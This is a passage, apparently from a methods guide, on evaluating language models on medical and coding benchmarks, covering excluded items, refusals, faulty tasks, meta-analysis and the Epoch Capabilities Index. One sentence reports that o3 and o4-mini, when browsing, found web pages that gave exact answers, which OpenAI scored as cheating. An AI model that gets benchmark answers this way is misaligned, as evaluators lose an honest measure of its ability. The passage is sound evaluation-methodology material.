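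In conversational tests, a language model may play the user as well as the agent. Tau-bench works this way, and a simulated user who leaves out an important detail can make the agent fail. When Epoch AI compared providers on tau-bench, it used GLM-4.6 for both roles and changed the provider for both at once. A lower score could come from a worse agent, a worse simulated user or both. Keeping the simulated user on one provider while changing the agent's would separate the effects.

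### A triage test that allowed only one answer

A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, shows why the format of a conversation matters in medicine. In early 2026, researchers reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, a member of OpenAI's health team objected that the test used invented cases and forced the model to choose a multiple-choice answer after a single message, without a chance to ask questions.

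OpenAI reran the published cases and let the model reply freely. The model asked for more information in more than 80% of the cases where it had appeared to underestimate the danger. A group at Macquarie University made a similar argument in a preprint, calling the original rate "highly contingent on evaluation format".

The objection is sound, because a triage nurse would normally ask questions too, and a forced choice from incomplete information does not show what would happen in a conversation. But OpenAI's figure counts requests for information, not correct advice. A model that asks a good question may still tell the patient to wait until tomorrow, and a frightened patient may not reply at all. The rerun therefore does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe in emergencies.

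OpenAI also said that the underestimates came from only two clinical scenarios, with about 85% from one of them. If so, the 52% depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included and how many versions of each they wrote. Treating the versions as independent cases would make the figure look far more precise than it is.

A better test would give a simulated patient a fixed set of facts, let the model ask the patient questions, and score the model's final advice. It should also record what the model says before it has all the facts, in case the patient stops replying. Running the forced-choice version on the same scenarios would show how much of the original error rate came from the format.

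### One protocol for every model or the best for each

A standard protocol gives every model the same conditions. Developers cannot tune it to their own models, and other researchers can repeat it. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning to the benchmark. ARC Prize says that its standard setup gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game, and that a truly general system should be able to cope with that setup.

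But testing every model under the same conditions can favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and its products let them do so. A setup that discards the reasoning tests those models under conditions that few customers would use. Standard protocols also go out of date because their designers could not plan for features that did not yet exist.

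Letting each model use its best protocol avoids this problem, but the scores then partly measure how much work went into each setup, and a developer will usually put more work into its own model than into a competitor's. Tests run with products such as Claude Code, a coding tool that Epoch AI suggests for measuring what the best systems can do, are also harder to reproduce than tests run with a simple open scaffold.

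A hospital choosing a product should test it the way its staff will use it, including any tools and search that come with it. The score then applies to the whole product and is weak evidence about the model inside it. A study of which model is better should use a standard protocol for its main comparison. If the budget allows, the researchers should run the same items again with each developer's recommended settings. If the models stay in the same order, the conclusion depends little on the protocol. If the order changes, the researchers should report both results and not name a single winner.

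If researchers tune the models' setups, they should tune each one equally. They can try the same number of prompts for each model on the development items, set the same cost limit per question, and freeze every setup before running the test items. This does not guarantee that each model reaches its best score, but it prevents researchers from comparing a well-tuned favourite with a poorly tuned baseline.

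## Questions left out, refused or failed

Even with a sound subset and a fixed protocol, a study can end up scoring a different set of questions from the one planned. Researchers remove questions with images, set aside unclear answers, skip refusals, lose questions to software failures and discard questions that look faulty after the run. Each of these changes the number of questions the score is out of. If the lost questions were harder than average, or if more were lost for one model than for another, the score is biased.

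The size of the error depends on how many items are missing and how differently the model would have done on them. If m of N items are missing,

reported score − full score = (m/N) × (accuracy on kept items − accuracy on missing items)

Suppose a model gets 80% of the kept items right and would have got 50% of the missing ones right. If a tenth of the items are missing, its score is 80% instead of 77%.

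### SWE-bench Verified with 477 tasks

A footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) says that the company left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they would not run on its infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* names 23 omitted tasks, and its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the same ones. The GPT-5 page describes them as problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass", which presumably means that even the original programmers' fix could fail the tests on OpenAI's machines.

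If so, leaving them out was reasonable, because those tests could not separate good fixes from bad ones. OpenAI also used the same 477 tasks for all the models it compared. Comparisons with other organisations are harder. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the problems and ran all 500 for later models. The 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out typically have tests that need network access, or project versions that are incompatible with other software they require.

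In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful for measuring leading models and stopped reporting scores on it. The same problem can arise on any benchmark where some tasks fail to run.

### Best-case and worst-case scores

Suppose a model solves 330 of the 477 tasks, a score of 69.2%. Its score on the full benchmark would be 66.0% (330/500) if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 70.6% (353/500) if it solved them all. These bounds hold however hard the missing tasks are. The gap between them always equals the share of tasks missing, here 4.6 percentage points.

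OpenAI published the lower bound for GPT-4.1 itself. The other bounds in the table follow from the reported scores.

| Model | Tasks run | Reported score | Missing tasks all failed | Missing tasks all solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 477 | 68.1% | 65.0% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 477 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

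Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* notes the different denominators. GPT-5's reported lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is 0.4 points, but either model could be ahead on the full benchmark, because Claude's score lies within GPT-5's possible range once the 23 missing tasks are counted. GPT-5 would have to solve about 15 of them to draw level. Because OpenAI named the missing tasks, Anthropic could remove this uncertainty by publishing Claude's score on the other 477. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 is about 20 points, too large for any result on the 23 tasks to reverse.

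The worst case is usually too pessimistic. For 11 of the 16 tasks it excluded, Epoch AI found at least one successful run on a public leaderboard, so a strong model would probably solve some of them. The bounds are also very conservative when the same tasks are left out for both models. To overtake o3, o4-mini would have to solve at least five more of the 23 omitted tasks than o3, but similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

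Small omissions matter more when the leading models' scores are close. In September 2026 the top three scores on the Vals AI leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. A model that solves 485 of 500 tasks could score from 96.9% to 100% on a subset of 477, depending on which tasks are left out.

### Images and unclear answers in the first ChatGPT exam studies

Two studies from early 2023 show how much these choices affected the first reports that ChatGPT could pass the US medical licensing exam. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, started with 376 official sample questions from the exam's three parts, called Steps, and removed those with images, which left 350. (The paper gives 102 questions for Step 2CK, but its total and percentages fit 109.)

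Each question was asked in three formats, and two physicians rated the answers as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. Accuracy was reported both excluding the indeterminate answers and counting them in the denominator. The table lists the score without them first.

| Format | Step 1 | Step 2CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, no options | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |
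| Multiple choice | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
| Multiple choice with reasons | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |

The open-ended Step 1 figures correspond to 54 accurate answers, 18 inaccurate and 47 indeterminate. Dropping the indeterminate answers raised the score by almost 30 points, and Step 1 went from ChatGPT's lowest-scoring exam in that format to its highest.

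Kung and colleagues put the pass mark at about 60% and concluded that ChatGPT performed at or near it on all three exams. That conclusion depends on dropping the indeterminate answers. With those included, ChatGPT got 36.1% on Step 1 in the original multiple-choice format, far below a pass. A student who failed to choose an option would get no credit, so the lower figures are the right ones to compare with the pass mark. The best-case bound does not apply here, since ChatGPT replied to these questions but gave no usable answer.

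Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on free practice questions from the board that writes the exam in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*. They removed questions with images and those whose answer options formed a table, leaving 87 for Step 1 and 102 for Step 2. ChatGPT got 64.4% of the Step 1 questions and 57.8% of the Step 2 questions right. The researchers read each reply to see which option, "if any", ChatGPT had chosen, but reported only correct and incorrect answers, so a reply that chose nothing presumably counted as incorrect.

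If each set originally had 120 questions, Gilson and colleagues removed 33 of the Step 1 questions, more than a quarter. ChatGPT's score on the full Step 1 set could then be anywhere from 46.7% to 74.2%. Their claim that it reached a passing level on Step 1 therefore applies only to the text questions.

Gilson and colleagues' Step 1 score is 8.6 points above Kung and colleagues' multiple-choice result when indeterminate answers are excluded, and 28.3 points above it when they are included. The second comparison is fairer. Different questions may explain part of the 28.3-point gap, and Kung and colleagues' raters may have marked as indeterminate some replies that Gilson and colleagues would have matched to an option.

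ChatGPT could not read images at the time, so both teams had good reason to remove questions that included them. For later models, removing these questions can hide a weakness. *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?* (2025) tested the model on 119 Step 1 questions and kept the images. ChatGPT-4o got 107 right (89.9%), including 16 of the 23 questions with images and 91 of the 96 without. Removing the image questions would have raised its score to 94.8%. On a British exam where only five of the 100 questions had pictures, removing those five would have changed the score by less than a point.

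Large tests can have this problem too. *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* (2024) excluded 352 image questions from a bank of 2,729 and reported 55.8% accuracy on the rest. The sampling margin of error on that score is only about plus or minus two points, but accuracy on the whole bank could be anywhere from 48.6%, if every excluded question is counted as wrong, to 61.5%, if every one is counted as right.

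In some specialties, removing images also changes what the exam tests. Eye doctors rely heavily on images to make a diagnosis, but *Performance of ChatGPT on Ophthalmology-Related Questions Across Various Examination Levels* (2024) left out every question with a picture or table, so its scores are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT can diagnose from images.

### Refusals and empty answers

How a study scores refusals can decide which model ranks first. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports an accuracy and a hallucination rate on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The two rates add up to less than 100% for each model, so the hallucination rate is probably the share of all questions the model answered wrongly, and the remainder is probably the share it did not answer.

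| PersonQA | o3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 47% |
| Wrong | 33% | 16% |
| No answer | 8% | 37% |
| Accuracy if unanswered questions count as wrong | 59% | 47% |
| Accuracy if unanswered questions are dropped | 64% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong | 26 points | 31 points |

On this reading, o3 answers more questions correctly, but o1 is right more often when it answers. On F1, the combined measure that Haas and colleagues used for SimpleQA Verified, o3 leads by 61% to 58%, but o1 leads if each wrong answer loses a point.

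For an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a refusal should count as wrong, as in the MedQA test by Freyer and colleagues. A clinic may prefer a model that declines to guess, because a doctor can look up the answer. A study for clinics should therefore report the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered, and state in advance which combined score it will use to compare models. Accuracy on answered questions should never be reported alone, since a model could reach 100% by answering only one easy question.

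Empty answers raise the same issue in programming tests. For models before o3-mini, OpenAI gave each model five tries at a SWE-bench task and averaged only the tries that produced a code change. A model with one correct change and four empty replies would get full credit for the task. A task counted as failed if all five replies were empty. OpenAI used a different setup for o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, and it says the error rate in that setup does not significantly affect the results.

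Counting every unreadable reply as wrong can unfairly lower a model's score. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from about 46% to 54% when a language model, instead of a fixed text pattern, extracted the answers, while GPT-4.1's score changed by less than a point. OpenAI's comparison lists GPT-4o at 46.0%, apparently the fixed-pattern score, and GPT-4.1 at 66.3%. Extracting both models' answers with a language model would cut the 20-point gap to about 12.

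### Questions that turn out to be faulty

A question with a wrong answer key penalises models that answer correctly, so leaving it in makes the score less accurate. If reviewers can establish the right answer, they should correct the key and rescore every model. If no answer is defensible, they should drop the question for every model. The search for such questions can itself bias scores, because people tend to reread the ones that models got wrong.

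OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks (about 82) had serious faults. Most of these had tests that required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name.

Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, dropping them would raise its score from 80.0% to 95.7%. If it solved 31 of them, its score would rise only to 88.3%. A model may pass such a test because the original fix was in its training data. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Dropping faulty tasks can therefore change a ranking for a good reason, by removing credit for memorised answers.

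The top model on the Vals AI leaderboard failed 15 tasks. If Vals AI used the same tests, that model passed at least about 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. In that case, either the model had memorised many of the fixes or OpenAI had overestimated how hard these tasks were.

An audit of difficult tasks also tends to miss tests that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated search flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. A review of these by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken, while a separate panel of engineers counted 249. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI estimated that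 about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The denominator would be either 531 or 482 tasks, depending on the choice of reviewers. The best model passed 80.3% of the full set and failed about 144 tasks. Even by the smaller count of broken tasks, 200, it must therefore have passed at least 56 of them. A team that removed only the broken tasks its model had failed would still count those doubtful passes. Reviewers should not know which model gave which answer, and should also check a random sample of the questions that models got right.

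### Deciding what to exclude

Researchers should write the exclusion rules before the run and apply them to every model. The right rule depends on whether the test or the model caused the problem.

| Problem | Main score | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| No model in the study can read images | Remove image questions before the run | Number removed, and that the score covers text only |
| Some models can read images | Keep the questions if the study is about the whole exam | Score on text questions |
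| Task cannot run on the test machine | Remove it for every model | Task identifiers and bounds |
| Temporary server error | Retry up to the same limit for every model | Errors that remain, and bounds |
| Refusal, empty reply or no clear choice | Count as wrong | Share of each, and accuracy on answered questions |
| Model runs out of time or tokens | Count as wrong under the stated limit | Number of cases |
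| Wrong answer key | Correct it and rescore every model | Scores before and after |

Whether to count provider errors depends on the purpose of the evaluation. They provide little evidence about a model's medical knowledge, but a hospital testing a finished product should count them, because its staff would face the same failures.

Evaluations also need a rule for scoring attempts that cheat. When o3 and o4-mini could browse the web, OpenAI used another model to look for attempts that had found a page giving the exact answer, and counted those attempts as incorrect. This keeps the denominator the same and removes any gain from finding the answer, but it may understate ability, since the model might have solved some of those questions unaided. Rerunning those questions with the page blocked would give a fairer score.

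A report should give both denominators and the underlying counts. The report for the invented example could read: "The model solved 330 of the 477 tasks we ran (69.2%). We could not run 23 tasks, so its score on all 500 lies between 66.0% and 70.6%."

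## Reporting results and comparing them across studies

Giving both denominators lets readers work out how much the missing questions could change a score. To compare that score with one from another study, they also need to know which questions the model answered, how the team ran the test and the outcome of each question. Statistical methods can partly make up for missing details or different questions, but their assumptions are often doubtful.

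### What to publish

| Publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Item identifiers and the version of the file | Run another model on the same items |
| Sampling frame, method and seed | Repeat the draw |
| Exclusion rules, with the number of items each removed | See what the score covers and calculate bounds |
| Exact prompts, worked examples and settings | Repeat the protocol |
| Model version, provider and test dates | Tell whether two studies tested the same model |
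| Harness version and the exact version of the code | Reproduce the scoring |
| The answer and grade for each item | Make paired comparisons, reweight and regrade |
| An interval, and the population it refers to | Judge whether chance could explain a difference |

The answers and grades for each item are the most useful of these. If one team runs a whole benchmark and publishes the answers and grades, a later team that can run only 100 of the questions can look up how the earlier models did on those 100.

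Item-level results also show which questions are hard for models. Keller and colleagues fitted a generalised linear mixed model to results from 22 models to estimate question difficulty and model ability together. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Stratifying a sample by those labels would therefore add little precision.

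Published questions can end up in future training data, and some contain patient details or copyrighted text. A team can keep the text private and still publish a coded identifier for each question with each model's grade on it. Others can then make paired comparisons between the models in the study, though they can't test new models.

A few sentences can report the main result, as in this invented example: "We drew 300 of the 1,273 questions in the four-option MedQA test split at random and excluded none. Model X got 261 right (87.0%, 95% interval 82.7% to 90.3%) and model Y got 249 right (83.0%, 78.3% to 86.8%). X alone was right on 27 questions and Y alone on 15, so X leads by 4.0 points (−0.2 to 8.2). The intervals apply to US medical licensing questions of this kind."

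### What guidelines ask about sampling

Evaluation guidelines usually ask authors to explain how they chose their questions but do not require a random sample. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) require authors to justify their choice of benchmark. They recommend that authors also justify how they sampled problems from it and, if the sampling was not random, discuss what that means for generalising the results.

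Baltes and colleagues' examples concern how benchmark builders chose their problems, such as the GitHub issues in SWE-bench. Their advice on adapting benchmarks applies more directly to subsets. They recommend documenting the changes and, where feasible, reporting scores on both the original and the adapted version. A team that uses a subset to save money can't report both scores for every model, but it could run one cheap model on the whole benchmark to see whether the subset is easier or harder.

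The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends using a power analysis, where possible, to set the number of items. It also recommends trying out prompts on different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, and it recommends that evaluators record why they chose their split.

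On a small benchmark, that split leaves too few questions for the final score. GPQA Diamond would have 40 to 59 left, which gives a margin of error of 10 to 12 points for a model that scores 80%. According to a footnote in the guide, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of items usually matters more. Tuning on a different set of similar questions would leave all 198 questions for the test.

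The guide builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. In a separate statistical report for NIST, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether a score refers only to the questions in the benchmark or to a wider population of similar questions.

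In medicine, the METRICS checklist by Sallam and colleagues is more direct and includes items on the number of questions and on randomisation. Medical authors can also use TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for biomedical uses of language models, and CHART, a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice.

### How much studies report

Most published scores lack the details needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* checked its collection of more than 100,000 results for basic settings such as the prompt template, temperature and token limit. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outside organisations' records contained 16.6% of them. These figures may overstate the problem, because the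 database may lack settings that appear only in the text of a report.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers can rarely check a score against an independent one. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Epoch AI found much closer agreement when it checked eight GPQA Diamond scores, but it checked only one simple benchmark and used a consistent set-up.

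Sharing materials does not guarantee that others can use them. Baltes and colleagues describe a review of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results.

Medical studies have similar gaps. *Large language model use in clinical oncology* (Carl, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies of cancer questions and related tasks. Of these, 21 published their prompts and the models' outputs, 12 repeated their questions to see whether the answers changed, and 9 started a new chat for each question. None used a reporting guideline specific to AI, though Carl and colleagues note that the guidelines available at the time did not suit language models.

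A shared file format would make it easier to combine results. Every Eval Ever is a format and public repository for total scores and item-level results, with software that converts the output of HELM, the lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. *Evaluation Cards* builds on it by matching different names for the same model and tracing each score to the exact questions used. For example, it traces a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, as run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

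### Pooling scores in a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into a weighted average. The simplest version, called a fixed-effect or common-effect analysis, assumes that every study estimates the same true score and that their results differ only by chance. It weights each study by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so larger studies get more weight.

A random-effects analysis allows the true score to differ between studies, which is called heterogeneity. It estimates the variance between studies and adds this to each study's own variance before calculating the weights, which makes the weights more equal.

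The five GPT-4 results on the 2022 Chinese licensing exam show how the two methods work.

| Team | Questions | GPT-4 score | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming | 600 (whole exam) | 72.7% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| Fang | 600 (whole exam) | 73.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Wu | 494 (curated) | 69.2% | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Tong | 160 (random) | 81.3% | 10.3% | 17.7% |
| Wang | 100 (hand-picked) | 84.0% | 7.3% | 15.6% |
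| Pooled score | | | 73.9% | 75.4% |

The random-effects analysis more than doubles the weight of the 100 hand-picked questions, which moves the pooled score further from the results of the two teams that ran the whole exam. Meta-analysis reduces random error but can't detect a biased selection of questions, and a random-effects analysis can give that selection more influence.

The usual measure of heterogeneity is I² (I-squared), the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. It starts from Q, the sum of each study's squared distance from the fixed-effect average, divided by its squared standard error. If only chance were at work, Q would be about k − 1 for k studies. The formula is:

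I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q

A negative result counts as zero. Here Q is 18.8 and its expected value is 4, so I² is 79%. The 79% is only an illustration, because the formula assumes independent samples and these five tests share questions.

I² depends on the precision of the studies as well as on how much their true scores differ. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, I² is about 50% when each study has a standard error of 10 points and about 96% when each has a standard error of 2. Studies with many questions have smaller standard errors, so they tend to produce a high I² even when their scores differ only moderately. A meta-analysis should therefore also report the spread of the scores in points.

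### A pooled score for 36 licensing exam studies

*Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 studies and found an average accuracy of 72%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 75%. GPT-4 averaged 81%, Bing 79%, Claude 74%, Gemini or Bard 70%, and GPT-3.5 60%. Heterogeneity across the studies, measured by I², was 99%.

They describe the data as covering 63 language models, but the data are 63 results from five model families, including 30 for GPT-4 and 23 for GPT-3.5. The pooled score of 72% mostly reflects that mix. Weighting each family's average by its number of results gives 72.3%. If researchers had tested GPT-3.5 less often, the pooled score would have been higher without any model improving.

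The interval of 70% to 75% describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of scores to expect from another study. Individual results ranged from 43% to 90%.

Comparing groups of studies is also risky. Studies that included image questions had a pooled accuracy of 78%, compared with 71% for text-only studies, and Nouri and colleagues conclude that images improved accuracy. But only nine studies included images, and those studies may have used stronger models or easier exams. In the Step 1 test that kept its images, ChatGPT-4o did much worse on the image questions than on the rest.

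The gap between two models within each study is more informative, because both models answered the same exam. Four of the studies that tested both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reported these scores:

| Study | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicknell | 750 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Funk | 2,700 | 86% | 58% | 28 points |
| Guillen-Grima | 182 | 87% | 63% | 24 points |
| Flores-Cohaila | 180 | 86% | 77% | 9 points |

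GPT-4 clearly did better in all four, but the size of its lead depended on the exam and protocol. A meta-analysis of such gaps would remove differences in exam difficulty that affect both models equally. It would still need to allow for heterogeneity, since gaps of 9 and 30 points can't both be typical.

### An I² of 0% in the oncology review

Carl and colleagues pooled 27 of their 34 studies. In studies that tested a single model, GPT-4 averaged 78.0% and GPT-3.5 averaged 63.6%, with standard deviations between studies of 16 and 23 points. They reported an I² of 0% and interpreted it as "substantial variability". In their limitations, they again attributed the low I² to high heterogeneity.

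This is the reverse of what I² means. A value of 0% indicates that the results vary no more than chance would explain.

The I² of 0% is probably wrong, because the scores varied a great deal. The median number of questions was 51, which gives a standard error of about six points for a score of 78%. If chance were the only cause of the variation, the GPT-4 scores would have a standard deviation of roughly six points instead of 16. An I² of around 90% would fit the published spread much better. An error in the variances, such as not dividing them by the number of questions, could produce the 0%. Carl and colleagues are right that the studies disagree, but the evidence for this is the standard deviations, not I².

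The review also combined different measures of success. It accepted any percentage of correct answers, including sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects. Sensitivity alone can make a model look excellent even if it misclassifies most of the other cases. In one of the reviewed studies, GPT-4 identified 95.7% of the emergency patients who needed admission but only 18.2% of those who could go home.

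GPT-4 scored 14 points higher than GPT-3.5 across studies that tested a single model, but only six points higher (79% to 73%) across studies that compared several models. Part of the 14-point gap may come from GPT-3.5 having faced harder questions or stricter graders than GPT-4 did. The six-point gap could also reflect differences between studies, because some of the multi-model studies tested only one of these two models.

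### Linking two studies through a reference model

If two studies used different questions but both tested the same model, that reference model, R, can link their results, because its score on each set of questions gives an indication of how hard that set was. Suppose model A and model B each answered 200 questions from different subsets, and R answered both subsets.

| | Score | R's score on the same subset | Lead over R in log-odds |
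|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 80% | 0.27 |
| Model B | 78% | 70% | 0.42 |

A's score is six points higher than B's, but R scored higher on A's questions than on B's. The log-odds of a correct answer are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A's log-odds are ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66 and R's on the same questions are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so A leads R by 0.27. By the same calculation, B leads R by 0.42.

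B is therefore 0.15 ahead of A. B should score about 86% on A's questions, compared with A's 84%. A should score about 75% on B's questions, compared with B's 78%.

Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The variance of a score's log-odds is approximately 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the proportion answered correctly. Adding the variances for all four scores and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.35, and so a 95% margin of error of about 0.7. The interval for B's lead runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so we can't tell whether A or B is ahead.

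This calculation ignores that R answered the same questions as A and the same questions as B. With item-level results, the teams could use that pairing. If A's and B's results each had a correlation of 0.5 with R's, the margin would fall to about 0.5, still more than three times the estimated lead. Reducing the margin to 0.15 would take about 2,200 questions per subset with pairing, or 4,300 without it.

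The link also depends on several assumptions:

- R is the same version in both studies, with the same settings.
- Each study tests its own model and R under comparable conditions.
- Neither team chose questions that favour its model over R.
- A's and B's leads over R, in log-odds, would be the same on the other subset.

The last assumption fails if the models have different strengths. For example, if A's subset is mostly pharmacology and B's is mostly surgery, B's larger lead may only mean that B is better than R at surgery. Testing a second reference model on both subsets is a partial check. If R scores much higher on A's questions than on B's but the second model scores the same on both, a single adjustment for difficulty won't work.

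The choice of scale can also change which model has the larger lead over R. Suppose A scores 98% where R scores 95%, and B scores 60% where R scores 50%. B's lead is larger in percentage points (10 to 3), but A's is larger in log-odds (0.95 to 0.41). Log-odds fit the item response formula used for short tests, but this doesn't prove that they are the right scale for a particular set of questions.

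A good reference model is neither too strong nor too weak for the questions. If R gets 198 of 200 right, its log-odds alone have a margin of error of about 1.4, compared with 0.35 if it gets 160 right. An open model is preferable because later teams can still run the same version, whereas a company may withdraw or update its own models. Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model as a baseline so that others can reproduce part of the study. Teams still have to use the same settings and check that their providers run the model properly.

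Running A on B's questions is better than any link. For public multiple-choice questions, this may cost only a few cents. Linking is mainly useful when a model is no longer available, the questions are secret, or people have to run the test by hand.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses hundreds of models with overlapping benchmarks instead of a single reference model. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

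Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model's ability is its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the table of known scores. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula would give the same ECI, about 150, to a model that took only WeirdML and scored 59% and a model that took only ARC-AGI and scored 72%.

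The link through R assumed that a given log-odds lead means the same on both subsets, and the slope corrects for cases where it doesn't. If the slope of B's subset were 1.5 times that of A's, B's lead of 0.42 would be equivalent to 0.28 on A's subset, almost the same as A's 0.27. Detecting such a difference in slope requires several reference models of different ability.

Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero, and adjusts the maximum on benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after this step, since scores near either end are weak evidence of its capability. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% credible interval for its position relative to those two.

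The formula fits most benchmarks reasonably well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which supports using a single number. Some of that correlation arises because the data span several years, and almost any benchmark ranks a new model above a very old one.

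A single number still hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

The index also depends on which scores are available. Some come from developers, who may have published only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards. But it takes each model's highest score across settings and providers, which tends to favour models that people have tested in more ways. A model's ECI can change when new data arrive, even if its own scores stay the same.

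Because the method uses total scores, it can't check whether two studies ran the same items. It also treats each benchmark as a separate entry in the fit, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Item-level results would avoid this, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

Researchers disagree about whether equal gaps on the scale represent equal improvements. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. This objection matters for claims that progress has doubled in speed, but much less for deciding which of two models is ahead.

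For a hospital, the more serious limitation is that the 59 benchmarks include neither MedQA nor HealthBench, so a higher ECI is only indirect evidence that a model will give better medical answers. Researchers could build a medical index in the same way, but they would need many models tested on several of the same medical benchmarks under similar protocols.

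## Two 2026 comparisons of clinical AI tools with opposite results

In June 2026, two research teams compared general-purpose language models with AI tools built for doctors and reached opposite conclusions. One found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The other found that OpenEvidence did better than models from the same three companies. Both clinical tools are chatbots that base their answers on medical literature or reference texts they look up.

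### General models ahead: the NYU Langone study

The first study came mainly from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, drew 500 questions at random from MedQA and 500 HealthBench prompts that needed only a single reply. The final article, published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used newer general models and added a third test.

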